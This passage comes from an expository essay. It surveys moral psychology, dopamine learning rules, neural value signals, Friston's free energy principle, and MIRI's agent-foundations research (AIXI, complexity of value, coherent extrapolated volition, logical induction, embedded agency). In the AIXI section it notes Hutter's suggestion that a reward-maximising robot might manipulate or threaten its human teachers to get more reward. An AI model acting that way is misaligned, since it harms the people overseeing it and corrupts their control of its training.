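Several critics replied in the same issue of the journal. The psychologist Paul Bloom objected that people also moralise things that have little to do with cooperation, such as a man having sex with a pig. Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban cited bans on selling kidneys, which prevent deals that would benefit both sides. They also noted that most people think it wrong to kill one person to save five, although saving five looks like the more cooperative result.

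Curry and colleagues answered that sexual morality may be a set of solutions to problems of cooperation over sex, and they suggested an explanation under each of their seven types of cooperation. For instance, infidelity breaks an agreement, and pursuing someone else's partner resembles theft. They also argued that evolved rules for cooperation would sometimes misfire, especially in new situations such as organ transplants. This is plausible and fits Tooby and Cosmides's account of drives. But if rules that promote cooperation support the theory and rules that hinder cooperation count as side effects, it is hard to see which moral rule could refute the theory. Crick had the same worry about his frozen accident theory of the genetic code.

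Moral foundations theory, the best-known alternative to Curry's list, has problems too. It includes purity, which Curry's list leaves out, but *The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology* describes that category as so varied that researchers can apply it to almost any moral context. *Differentiating Social and Moral Norms in Perceived Internalization* finds mixed evidence for the theory's five-part division.

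Even if the list of seven values is right, it doesn't determine what people will think when two of them conflict. The philosopher David Wong gave an example from Chinese philosophy. Confucius said a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep, while the later Confucian Xunzi said a son should follow what is right rather than his father. Both presumably valued family and property. Curry and colleagues expect societies to rank the seven values differently depending on which problems of cooperation they face most, but they could not measure the rankings with their data. Seven values can be ranked in 5,040 ways, and real priorities also depend on how much is at stake. So even if a short list covers what people everywhere value, there may be no short theory of their moral judgements.

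### A learning rule in dopamine neurons

The most successful mathematical theory of how brains assign value came from research on animal learning. In the late 1960s Leon Kamin taught rats that a cue predicted an outcome, then added a second cue alongside the first. The rats learned almost nothing about the second cue, even though the outcome followed it every time. Psychologists call this blocking. In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner explained it with an equation in which animals learn only when an outcome surprises them. Kamin's rats already expected the outcome from the first cue, so it didn't surprise them when the second cue was added.

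In the 1980s Richard Sutton, who later wrote *The Bitter Lesson*, and Andrew Barto extended this idea to events that unfold over time. In their method, temporal-difference learning, each situation s has a value V(s), which is an estimate of the reward still to come. When the learner moves from s to the next situation s′ and receives a reward r, it updates the estimate:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

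The expression in square brackets is the reward prediction error. It compares the reward received plus the value of the new situation with what the learner had expected. The learning rate α sets how far each error moves the estimate, and γ reduces the value of rewards further in the future.

Suppose a monkey sees a light, waits a moment and gets juice worth 1. All values start at 0, α is 0.5 and, to keep things simple, γ is 1. On the first trial the juice is a complete surprise, so the error is 1 and the value of waiting rises to 0.5. On the second trial, going from the light to the wait produces an error of 0.5, because waiting is now worth something, and the value of the light rises to 0.25. The errors continue like this:

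| Trial | Light comes on | Wait begins | Juice arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| After many trials | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The error moves from the juice back to the light. It stays there because the monkey can't predict when the light will come on. If the juice then fails to arrive, the error at the moment it was due is −1.

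In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague compared this pattern with recordings from neurons in the midbrains of macaques. These neurons release dopamine, a chemical that affects how connections between other neurons change. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026) report in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* that between 55% and 80% of the recorded dopamine neurons behaved almost exactly as the rule predicts. They fired more at an unexpected reward or at a cue that predicted one, did not react to a fully expected reward, and fired less when an expected reward failed to come. The match was impressive because Sutton and Barto had not designed the rule to fit these neurons, and programmers had already used it to train a computer to play backgammon at master level.

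A match in timing doesn't show that dopamine causes learning. Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues tested this in 2013 with a version of Kamin's experiment. They used optogenetics, a technique that makes chosen neurons respond to light, to activate rats' dopamine neurons when the expected reward arrived. The rats learned about the second cue, as we'd expect if dopamine carries the prediction error and activating the neurons acts like a surprise. Other researchers later found that briefly silencing dopamine neurons has the effect of a disappointing outcome.

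### Exceptions to the rule

The dopamine theory was precise enough for experimenters to find where it fails. In 2013 they found that dopamine in one part of the brain rises steadily as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects, although the theory says such a reward should produce no error. A year later, Samuel Gershman showed that the rule can produce these ramps if value rises more and more steeply toward the goal. If the values at four points along a track are 1, 4, 9 and 16, and γ is 1, the errors between them are 3, 5 and 7. Learning would normally remove these errors, so the explanation also requires that the animal's internal scale of distance not change as it learns.

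Other exceptions are harder to fit into the theory. Many dopamine neurons don't signal reward prediction errors, and those that do mostly connect to one region, the ventral striatum. Some dopamine neurons respond when an animal gets a different reward from the one it expected, even if the two are about equally good. Under the standard rule, value is a single number, so swapping equally good rewards should produce no error. Dopamine also affects learning when there is no reward. Some researchers have responded with models in which different neurons have their own value functions. Others extend the idea of prediction error to everything an animal predicts about its surroundings. Dudhabhate and Costa think the field will probably either improve the theory substantially or abandon it.

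Cone, Clopath and Shouval (2024), in *Learning to express reward prediction error-like dopaminergic activity*, identify a problem with how the theory handles time. Nothing changes between the light and the juice except the time, so the brain needs some internal clock to tell one moment from the next. Standard versions of the theory assume a chain of neurons that fire one after another from the start of the cue. But an animal doesn't know in advance which cues will matter, so every sight and sound would need its own chain before any learning took place. There is also conflicting evidence on whether the error moves gradually backwards, as in the table, although versions of the rule with a memory of recent events don't require this movement.

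Researchers have confirmed the original discovery in several species with different recording methods, so these exceptions don't make it an accident. Dudhabhate and Costa note that the simple rule mostly works in tasks that a simple version of the rule can solve. The rule may resemble the ideal gas law, which needs extra terms under some conditions, though neuroscientists, unlike physicists, don't yet agree on the extra terms.

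### The time between rewards

Temporal-difference learning leaves the learning rate α open, and researchers usually choose whatever value fits the data. Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, found a law for it in mice. They played thirsty mice a short tone followed by a drop of sugar water, varied the time between trials, and counted how many trials passed before the mice began to lick at the tone. Multiplying the two gives the approximate training time:

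| Time between trials | Trials needed | Approximate total time |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 176 | 88 minutes |
| 60 seconds | 94 | 94 minutes |
| 300 seconds | 16.7 | 84 minutes |
| 600 seconds | 8.8 | 88 minutes |
| 3,600 seconds | 3.6 | 216 minutes |

When rewards came between 30 seconds and ten minutes apart, the mice took about an hour and a half to learn, however many rewards they received in that time. The amount they learned from each reward was therefore proportional to the time between rewards. Dopamine responses to the tone followed the same rule but appeared earlier, after about 36 trials when rewards were one minute apart and 3.6 when they were ten minutes apart. The rule failed when trials were an hour apart. It predicted that the mice would learn after 1.3 trials, but they took 3.6.

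To separate the effect of the time between rewards from that of the time between tones, the researchers then kept the tones 60 seconds apart but rewarded only half of them, so rewards came about every two minutes. The mice would have needed about 91 rewards to learn if the spacing of tones controlled learning, and about 44 if the spacing of rewards did. They needed 45. Tests on other groups of mice ruled out some simpler explanations. For example, the faster learning did not come from having fewer rewards each day, because mice that had only six trials a day, 60 seconds apart, learned as slowly per trial as those that had 50.

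Burke and colleagues explain the law by supposing that mice learn backwards. When a reward arrives, the brain registers whether the tone came before it, and later converts this into a prediction using Bayes' rule:

P(reward | tone) = P(tone | reward) × P(reward) / P(tone)

If the tone came before 90% of rewards, and tones are twice as common as rewards, then a reward follows 45% of tones. The brain can update P(tone | reward) only when a reward arrives, but it can update its estimates of how common tones and rewards are all the time. The calculation makes sense only if all these estimates cover the same stretch of the past, so when rewards are rarer, each one has to change P(tone | reward) more.

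This explanation is less secure than the law. An ordinary temporal-difference model fitted the data very badly, but a version with a learning rate adjusted by hand to follow the new law came much closer. Burke and colleagues' measure favoured their own model over the adjusted one by odds of about 16 to 1. They also object that temporal-difference learning gives no reason to expect the adjustment. Whichever model is right, the challenge to a clean theory of dopamine has come from another short law. It is unclear whether that law applies to much besides simple associations in mice. Burke and colleagues found the same proportionality when the outcome was an electric shock, but they suspect that learning a skill depends on repetition for other reasons.

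### Is there a common currency?

All the learning rules above take the size of the reward as an input. They don't explain why sugar water is rewarding to a thirsty mouse or how many drops would make up for a cold night. An animal that learned from food, warmth and company through a single error signal would need to put them on the same scale. Neuroscientists call such a scale a common currency, and it would be the nearest thing in the brain to the utility function that von Neumann and Morgenstern derived from their axioms.

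In 2006 Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad recorded neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes, while monkeys chose between different amounts of two juices. If a monkey is equally likely to take one drop of grape juice or three drops of apple juice, it seems to value a drop of grape three times as much as a drop of apple. Some neurons tracked this inferred value. They fired equally when the monkey chose one drop of grape or three of apple, regardless of which way it had to look to get the juice. Other neurons tracked the value of only one of the juices, or which juice the monkey had chosen.

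In 2020, Padoa-Schioppa, Sébastien Ballesta and colleagues electrically stimulated this region while monkeys considered their options. A weak current raised the apparent value of the offers and shifted the monkeys' choices in a predictable direction. A strong current disrupted the comparison and made their choices more erratic. So activity there can influence choices, which recordings alone could not establish.

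In *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex* (2021), Hayden and Niv argued that brains usually choose without computing value, which they define strictly as a single number for an item's worth that doesn't depend on what else is available. Most choices don't require such a number. A very thirsty person will take an orange over a car, and a person who has to get across town will take the car, without working out what either is worth. When two options are nearly equal, picking at random is almost as good as picking the better one. People also spend so long choosing between brands of tuna that the time is worth more than the money they save, which would be strange if their brains could easily convert time and money into the same units.

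Hayden and Niv propose instead that animals learn directly what to do. If reaching for the orange keeps turning out better than reaching for the apple, the brain can strengthen the tendency to reach for the orange without assigning the orange a value. Simple rules can account for many other choices. A person using the priority heuristic, for example, compares two gambles on one feature and considers the next only if the first doesn't settle the choice. This rule reproduces Allais's pattern of choices and some violations of transitivity. Hayden and Niv also cite Lichtenstein and Slovic's evidence that people construct preferences when asked for them.

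They concede that an algorithm that adds up future rewards of different kinds must measure them on one scale. But unlike economic value, that scale need not be consistent from one situation to the next. They also warn against saving the theory by letting an apple's value change with whatever the animal has just eaten, chosen or looked at, because value could then explain any choice.

The recordings also don't clearly show that neurons represent value in general. Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021), in *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values*, note that researchers have found signals matching value across much of the brain, even in the cerebellum, but that most of these studies varied only one feature of the reward, such as its size. In such a study, the activity of a neuron that responds only to the amount of juice would match value. Neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex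 also respond to smells, places and the rules of a task.

Zhou and colleagues also describe experiments in which researchers switched off this region in rats choosing between types and amounts of food pellets. Well-trained rats kept the same preferences and chose as consistently as before. But when the rats had first eaten their fill of one kind of pellet, they didn't adjust their choices normally. They also took longer to settle on a preference between pellets they hadn't seen paired before. Zhou and colleagues infer that the region holds a map of the task, which the brain uses to work out values when experience hasn't already supplied them.

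This could explain part of the disagreement. A rat that has made the same choice thousands of times may not need to compute anything, while an animal facing something new may have to. Alessandro Bongioanni and colleagues found some support for this in 2021. They used ultrasound to disrupt a different area, the medial frontal cortex, in monkeys choosing between unfamiliar options, and this changed how the monkeys estimated the options' values. Vincent McGinty and Shira Lupkin supported Padoa-Schioppa's view in 2023, reporting that variations in the value signals of many orbitofrontal neurons, taken together, helped explain why monkeys' choices varied from trial to trial. Both results make it harder to dismiss value signals as a by-product. But a common scale is most useful in situations like these, where monkeys choose between rewards in a laboratory, so the results don't show how often brains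 use one elsewhere.

### The free energy principle

The neuroscientist Karl Friston has proposed a much broader theory, intended to cover perception, action and wanting in anything that stays alive. According to his free energy principle, living things act as if to minimise a single quantity. It comes from statistics and is different from the physical free energy in Rashevsky's theory of the cell. One way of writing it is

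F = D[q(s) ‖ p(s | o)] − ln p(o)

Here o is what an organism senses, s is its hidden cause, p is the organism's model of the world and q(s) is what the organism currently believes about the cause. D measures how far these beliefs are from the ones that Bayes' rule would give, and is zero when they match. The last term, −ln p(o), measures how surprising the sensation is under the model.

Suppose a rabbit hears a rustle. Its model gives a 20% chance that a fox is nearby, a 90% chance of a rustle if there is a fox, and a 30% chance if there isn't. The overall probability of a rustle is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42, so the surprise is −ln 0.42, or 0.87. If the rabbit still believes there is a 20% chance of a fox, F is 0.98. If it raises its estimate to 43%, as Bayes' rule requires, F falls to 0.87. The rabbit can't reduce F further by changing its mind, but it can by acting, for example by going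 somewhere with fewer surprising noises.

Friston's free energy principle treats an animal's wants as expectations in its model of the world. An animal expects to be warm and fed, so being cold is surprising, and it acts to make its expectation come true. Critics objected that the least surprising place would be a dark, empty room, yet animals don't seek one out and stay there. Friston answered that an animal already expects to eat and move around, so a long stay in a dark room would be very surprising. That answers the objection, but it also means that a theorist has to put the animal's wants into the model before deriving any behaviour from it, as in expected utility theory.

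The charge that no observation could refute the principle has a similar basis. If an animal does something unexpected, a theorist can change the model so that the action minimises F. Friston accepted in a 2018 interview that nobody can falsify the principle itself, and compared it with Hamilton's principle of stationary action, from which physicists derive equations of motion. He argued that scientists can instead test specific theories of how brains carry it out.

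Takuya Isomura, Friston and colleagues published such a test in 2023. They grew networks of rat neurons in a dish and stimulated them with mixed signals from two hidden sources. The neurons gradually began to respond selectively to one source or the other, and a model based on minimising F predicted how the connections between them changed. This is evidence for that model, but if the prediction had failed, Isomura and Friston could have rejected the model and kept the principle.

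Friston's comparison with physics is partly fair, because Hamilton's principle also makes no predictions until physicists supply a formula, usually for a system's kinetic and potential energy. But the same few formulas work for planets, pendulums and thrown balls, and no biologist has found a comparably short formula for what rabbits expect. A researcher would still have to study rabbits to predict how much danger one will risk for a patch of clover.

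## The attempt to build alignment on theorems, 2000 to 2024

In 2000, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed an ideal agent that would start with almost no knowledge of its surroundings and learn everything from experience. That year, Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI came to focus on agent foundations, the search for useful theorems about ideal agents.

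### AIXI

Hutter's agent, called AIXI, acts in cycles. In cycle k it takes an action aₖ and then receives an observation oₖ and a reward rₖ, which is a number. It tries to collect as much reward as possible by the end of its life, in cycle m. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the whole agent on one line:

aₖ = arg max_{aₖ} Σ_{oₖrₖ} … max_{aₘ} Σ_{oₘrₘ} [rₖ + … + rₘ] Σ_{q : U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ} 2^(−ℓ(q))

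The formula is easiest to read from the right. U is a universal computer, which can run any program, and q is a program that might be generating everything AIXI experiences. The last sum covers every program that would respond to AIXI's actions with exactly these observations and rewards. A program of length ℓ(q) bits gets a weight of 2^(−ℓ(q)), so each extra bit halves its weight. Ray Solomonoff introduced this weighting in the 1960s as part of a theory of ideal prediction. The square brackets contain the total reward from now on. The remaining symbols mean that AIXI averages over what the world might do (Σ) and picks the best action (max) for each cycle until the end of its lifetime.

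Suppose AIXI has ten cycles left and can pull one of two levers in each. Only two programs fit its experience so far. In both, the left lever always gives a reward of 1. The right lever gives 0 in the shorter program and 3 in the other, which is two bits longer. The shorter program therefore has four times the weight, or a probability of 80%. Pulling the left lever every time gives a total of 10. If AIXI tries the right lever once, it learns which program is correct, and its total is 9 if the shorter one is correct or 30 if the longer one is. The average is 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 30 = 13.2, so AIXI tries the right lever, without needing a separate rule for when to experiment.

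Hutter proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, which means that no other agent does at least as well in every computable world and better in at least one. But a Pareto optimal agent can still do worse than others in our world. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) gives the example of a self-driving car. Nobody would want AIXI to drive it, because agents that already know something about the Earth would do better here. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Leike and Hutter then proved that every agent is Pareto optimal, including one that never does anything. If a rival ever chooses differently from a given agent, there is a computable world that gives the maximum reward forever after the agent's choice and no reward after any other. The rival does worse in that world, so it cannot do at least as well in every world.

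Leike and Hutter also showed how much AIXI depends on the choice of U. The same program can be short on one universal computer and long on another. Changing U adds at most a fixed number of errors to pure prediction, but it can permanently impair an agent that acts. They constructed a U that favours a world in which any departure from a certain routine means zero reward forever. This world looks normal as long as AIXI follows the routine, so AIXI never finds evidence against it. In one version AIXI gives this world a probability of 91%. If rewards average between 0 and 1, leaving the routine is then worth at most 0.09, and AIXI will keep to any routine with an expected average reward above 0.1. For example, it could go on predicting only a third of the digits in a binary sequence correctly, when tossing a coin would get half of them right.

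These choices of U are contrived, but nobody has satisfactorily defined a natural one. Solomonoff's theory of prediction is therefore cleaner than Hutter's theory of action.

### What an uncomputable ideal can teach

No computer can run AIXI, because it would need to know which programs eventually produce an output, and Alan Turing proved that no general method can determine this. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, showed that even a program that can revise its answer forever cannot always settle on what AIXI would do. One difficulty is telling whether two actions are exactly equally good. Such a program can settle on an action if the agent accepts any action within a small margin of the best, but nobody can know how long to run it.

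Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003) described a computable version of AIXI that does at least as well, by a formal measure, as any agent whose program has at most l bits and runs for at most time t per cycle. Each cycle takes this version time on the order of t × 2^l. Even for programs of 100 bits, about the length of a twelve-letter word, that is about 10^30 times t. Joel Veness, Hutter and colleagues later built a much rougher approximation that learned noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker and a version of Pac-Man without being told the rules.

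Chess has a similar ideal, a perfect player who works backwards from every possible ending. A few lines of mathematics define that player exactly, although no computer could finish the calculation. Engineers can use the definition to know what a chess program should approximate, but not to predict which mistakes a particular program will make, because those come from the program's shortcuts. AIXI has the same limitation as a guide to real agents, whose intelligence consists largely of shortcuts.

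AIXI also takes its reward as given. Hutter (2012) suggests that a robot controlled by AIXI might manipulate or threaten its human teachers to get more reward. He expected models of human intelligence to be messy and claimed a simple definition only for ideal rationality, but an agent that pursues reward perfectly is safe only if the reward is right.

### Is intelligence intelligible?

A short definition of ideal intelligence doesn't guarantee that a practical version will be simple. In the MIRI paper *How Intelligible is Intelligence?*, Salamon, Rayhawk and Kramár (2010) asked whether efficient methods for general intelligence follow from a few principles, as in physics, or have to be a collection of special cases.

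They thought the answer would affect how AI developed. If intelligence is highly intelligible, human-level AI is more likely to come from a conceptual breakthrough, with little warning, and might soon design much better successors. People might also understand it well enough to demonstrate that it was safe. If intelligence isn't very intelligible, progress should be gradual, and the resulting systems should be too complicated to prove safe.

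Some of Salamon and colleagues' evidence is theoretical. With unlimited computing power, a learning algorithm that fits in 100 lines of Python would eventually predict any source of data at least as well as any other computable method. But the No Free Lunch theorems, proved by David Wolpert and William Macready, limit what any learner can do with finite data. Suppose a learner sees three binary digits and has to guess the fourth. There are 16 possible sequences of four digits, and every guessing rule is right for exactly eight of them. A learner can do better than chance only if some sequences are more likely than others and its guesses favor the likelier ones. Salamon and colleagues infer that general intelligence is possible only if many different tasks share the same regularities, but the theorems don't show whether tasks in our world do.

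Their other evidence comes mainly from animals. Bigger brains go with greater intelligence among humans, among rats and across species, which suggests that evolution could increase intelligence by adding more of the same tissue, instead of having to find many unrelated tricks one at a time. Complex learning also evolved separately in octopuses and their relatives, crows, parrots, elephants and primates. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses resembled a flatworm, so complex learning seems fairly easy to evolve once an animal has a nervous system.

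Neither finding is very strong. Among humans, the correlation between brain size and measured intelligence is only about 0.24, so brain size accounts for around 6% of the variation. Eyes also evolved many times, despite being complicated organs with many specialised parts, so repeated evolution shows that something is useful and within reach, not that it is simple. Salamon and colleagues noted that people are far better at seeing than at long mental arithmetic, which suggests that specific abilities evolve more easily than general ones. They concluded that the evidence "weakly" favoured intelligibility and was extremely preliminary.

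They also assumed that simple design principles would produce understandable systems. Neural networks are a counterexample, because their training methods are simple but the resulting systems are opaque. Similarly, the fact that more of the same brain tissue produces more intelligence is evidence that minds can be grown in a simple way, but it is little evidence about whether anyone could understand them.

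### Complicated values, simple reasoning

MIRI's researchers did not expect human values to be as simple as reasoning. *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (Yudkowsky, 2011) defended the complexity of value thesis. The fullest statement of the thesis is *Complexity of value*, a page on Arbital, an online encyclopedia of alignment ideas. It begins with the philosopher William Frankena's list of things people value for their own sake, which includes life, knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom, adventure and a good reputation.

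Many people have tried to reduce such lists to one item, usually happiness. Giving people a little more freedom often makes them happier. But a powerful enough agent that cared only about happiness would look for the most efficient way to produce it, and might fill the universe with brains held in a state of maximum pleasure. The items seem to reduce to one another only as long as nobody optimizes very hard for any of them.

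The second part of the thesis is that value is fragile. If an exact description of a worthwhile future took 1,000 bytes, an AI with 950 of them might achieve none of the value rather than 95% of it. For example, it might get everything right about a good life except that somebody has to be conscious to live it.

Arbital contrasts this with reasoning about facts, which may need little more than a preference for simple hypotheses and a rule for updating them on evidence. Natural selection favoured ancestors who could find fruit and avoid poisonous snakes, and their descendants used the same brains to discover general relativity. An AI trained on many factual questions might likewise learn to answer very different questions. If values have no similarly simple core, an AI trained to behave well in familiar situations could become much more capable in new situations without behaving well in them.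 This pairing of clean agency with messy values is why MIRI's researchers were so worried.

One argument on the page is that we should expect attempts to compress human values to fail, because only about one 1,000-byte string in 10^24 has a description of 990 bytes or less. This argument is weak because that figure applies to strings chosen at random. A table of the planets' positions over a century is long, but a few equations and starting values generate it. Whether human values are more like the table or a random string depends on how evolution and culture produced them. The evidence on drives and moral rules in the previous section makes a very short description of human values unlikely, but it isn't enough to determine how long the shortest one is.

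The page also compares writing down what makes happiness worthwhile to writing a rule that recognises photographs of cats, which nobody can do by hand. Neural networks have since learned to recognise cats from labelled examples, so complexity alone doesn't prevent a machine from learning something. The page also raises the harder problem that the examples may not distinguish what people value from something similar. A slightly wrong idea of a cat would lead an AI to misfile a few photographs, but a powerful AI with a slightly wrong idea of a good life would look for cases where the difference mattered.

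In a comment on the page, one reader doubted that the degree of complexity matters for policy. The reader argued that even if everyone were certain they wanted only diamonds, nobody should commit irrevocably to one written definition of a diamond. The reply was that the degree of complexity does matter for modest tasks. If there were a simple way to tell good outcomes from catastrophes, people could safely ask an AI to paint all the cars pink without first solving the rest of the problem.

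### A pointer instead of a list

A short phrase can pick out something complicated without describing it. "The contents of the British Library" takes six words, but listing the contents would take millions. Yudkowsky hoped to specify human values this way, so that the theory could be short even though the values are complicated.

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, starts with a man called Fred who wants a diamond and asks for box A, wrongly thinking the diamond is in it. Giving Fred box A would follow his instruction but wouldn't help him, since he would have asked for box B if he had known the diamond was there. Yudkowsky proposes that a powerful AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, had become more like the people they wish they were, and had developed together. Under his proposal, the AI would act only where these extrapolated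 wishes agree.

He named three things that could go wrong. "Spread" is unpredictability in what a person would want, and "muddle" is inconsistency, as when someone would complain whether or not they got a banana. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person today. The AI would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. A strong, clear wish of 10% of humanity could outweigh a weak, muddled wish of 60%. If people's wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI should stop or call a programmer.

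The pointer is short in English, but nobody has made it formal. Yudkowsky wrote that the AI takes what it knows about Fred's brain, "does . . . something complicated", and produces Fred's volition. Arbital's later summary is that no one knows a simple rule for deriving people's true values from observations of them. The experiments on constructed preferences suggest why this is difficult. If what people want depends on how they are asked, what they would want after learning a thousand new facts may depend on the order in which they learn them. There might be many extrapolated Freds who disagree, and someone would have to choose among them.

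### Logical induction

A real agent also has to act before it has finished thinking, so it needs probabilities for the results of calculations it hasn't done. Standard probability theory doesn't allow for this. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, for example, that fact follows logically from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2. A statement must be at least as probable as anything that implies it, so a perfectly consistent reasoner has to be as sure of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2.

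*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives a weaker standard that a limited reasoner can meet. It treats the reasoner's probabilities as prices. A share in a mathematical claim is worth $1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false, and a reasoner that gives the claim a probability of 30% must buy or sell shares at 30 cents. Each day a theorem prover adds to a list of proved statements, and the reasoner sets new prices.

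A trader is a program that decides each day what to buy and sell at those prices. It must run in polynomial time, which roughly means that its running time doesn't grow too quickly as the days go by. A trader exploits the reasoner if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses never exceed some fixed amount. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no such trader can exploit it. This resembles the money pump argument for transitive preferences, but with a limit on how much computation the opponent can do. Without that limit, anyone who knew the digit of π could win money from a reasoner who didn't.

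Most of the proofs show how a trader could profit if the result were false. Suppose the price of a claim kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60. A trader could buy one share at the low price, sell it at the high price and make at least 20 cents each time, forever. So the price of every claim must eventually settle. Suppose instead that a simple program generates an endless series of theorems, each with a very long proof, and that the reasoner keeps pricing them at 70 cents. A trader could buy them all and wait for the proofs. A logical inductor must therefore learn to price the later theorems close to $1 long before anyone proves them. If the digits of π are hard to predict, it also learns to give a 10% probability to each distant digit being a 7.

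A logical inductor can handle claims about itself, such as "today's price of this claim is below 50 cents". At 30 cents the claim would be true and worth $1, and at 70 cents it would be false and worth nothing. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that over a series of such claims the price approaches 50 cents, so closely that traders cannot reliably profit from the difference. They also proved that a logical inductor learns what its own current probabilities are and, with some technical restrictions, trusts its future ones. Gödel's theorems rule out the corresponding kind of self-trust for systems that rely on proof alone.

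The paper includes an algorithm that does all this. It combines every possible trader into a single fund, with a budget for each, and searches for prices at which the fund can gain almost nothing. Such prices exist because traders' orders must change smoothly with the price. If the fund would buy a claim at the current price, the algorithm can raise the price until the fund stops buying or the price reaches $1, where buying can't make a profit.

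*Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) calls logical induction the "crown jewel" of research on this kind of uncertainty, and it is probably MIRI's strongest result. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) list twelve properties that researchers had wanted such a reasoner to have. They designed logical inductors to have only two of these properties, that a computer can run the inductors and that traders cannot exploit them, and the other ten followed. Logical induction is a good example of a clean theory because so many consequences follow from a short definition.

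The guarantees apply only in the long run. The price of every theorem eventually approaches $1, but no program can calculate how long this takes. If one could, it could also determine whether any claim is provable by waiting that long and checking the price, and no program can do that for every claim. The algorithm also wastes computing power and has no way to decide what is worth computing. Garrabrant and colleagues called it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical", but hoped it would give engineers an ideal with known properties to compare their approximations with. For safety, though, people need to know how wrong a system might be on the day they rely on it, and they can't learn that from a theorem about the limit.

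### An agent inside its world

Another defect of AIXI, which more computing power wouldn't fix, is that it is defined as separate from the world it acts on. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches a screen and presses buttons but is not in the game. A real AI runs on hardware in the same world it acts on. It can break or change that hardware, and other agents may be able to predict what it will do.

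Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant of MIRI named this gap in their 2018 essay "Embedded Agency". An embedded agent is smaller than its world, so it can't hold a complete model of that world. It may build successors smarter than itself, and its own parts may work against one another. Even comparing two actions becomes difficult. Suppose an agent knows its own program and can take either $5 or $10. It looks for a proof of what each choice would bring. If it proves that taking the $10 would bring nothing, it takes the $5. The statement it proved is then true, because the agent never takes the $10, and formal logic counts any "if" statement with a false condition as true. Löb's theorem implies that some simple agents of this kind do find such a proof and take the $5.

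AIXI also has trouble with other agents. It considers only worlds that are, roughly, computable. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that a world containing a second AIXI isn't computable, so AIXI never considers that it might be in such a world.

MIRI researchers found a partial repair in 2015. They imagined a device called a reflective oracle that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the oracle. It answers at random when any definite answer would lead to a contradiction. An agent with such an oracle can consider worlds that contain agents like itself. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of this approach, and note that a program that keeps improving its answers can approximate a suitable oracle. But the agent still needs unlimited computation, so the theory doesn't cover how a limited agent should reason about improving itself.

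Wyeth and Hutter also studied a simpler repair, in which AIXI predicts its own actions too. They proved that if an adversary chooses this agent's actions, the agent can fail to learn a world that repeats each action back to it. Nobody knows whether the agent would choose such actions itself.

### MIRI changes course

By then MIRI had largely moved away from this research. In a January 2024 strategy update, it announced that it would prioritise policy and public communication over technical work. It now considered alignment research very unlikely to succeed before companies built AI smarter than people, and wanted governments to agree to halt that development. Its agent foundations team left later that year. MIRI had already reported in December 2020 that another research programme, started in 2017 and mostly kept private, had not lived up to its hopes.

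MIRI therefore stopped mainly because it lacked time. Critics such as Richard Ngo had questioned whether a clean theory of rationality exists, but MIRI didn't give that as its reason for stopping. MIRI's lack of success doesn't show that the critics were right, because a small group worked on these problems for less than two decades, and many theories in physics and mathematics took longer.

### Understandable in principle?

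Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, still think that intelligence is understandable. In the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the page *Is intelligence understandable in principle?* gives the answer "Probably", and another page, *Intelligence Isn’t Ineffable*, gives four reasons.

They begin by pointing out that people have often wrongly assumed a mystery was permanent. As late as 1903, the physicist Lord Kelvin thought that life needed a "vital principle" beyond physics and chemistry. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks minds are beyond science, but most people who doubt that there is a clean theory don't think that. Biologists did explain life without a vital principle, but their explanation consists largely of a great many particular mechanisms, which shows that something can be fully understandable and still need a very long explanation.

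Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that intelligence must have some underlying regularity, because the brains that evolved to make hand axes later designed nuclear reactors. If every task needed its own principles, people would have had to evolve a special part of the brain to design reactors. This example is stronger evidence than brain size that some general method of learning exists. But both kinds of evidence are about how minds acquire abilities, and neither shows how orderly the contents of those minds are.

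They next argue that there must be a level of explanation between neurons and everyday psychology that science hasn't reached. Your mother can predict your behaviour better than the best formal model of a brain. Some people with amnesia tell the same joke word for word every time a nurse comes in, so something in the brain must be stable enough to produce it. But a computer that looked up its replies in an enormous, disorderly table would repeat itself just as reliably. And your mother has known you for decades and has a brain much like yours, so her success doesn't show that what she knows would fit in a short theory.

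Finally, Yudkowsky and Soares point to what researchers already understand. They think Solomonoff's weighting and other results have settled what makes one hypothesis simpler than another. That is mostly fair for prediction with plenty of data, where the choice of universal computer makes only a limited difference. For an agent that acts, Leike and Hutter's results show that this choice can determine how well it performs. Yudkowsky and Soares also cite Deep Blue, whose programmers could explain every part of it. But Deep Blue could only play chess, and nobody has built a general system that people understand as well.

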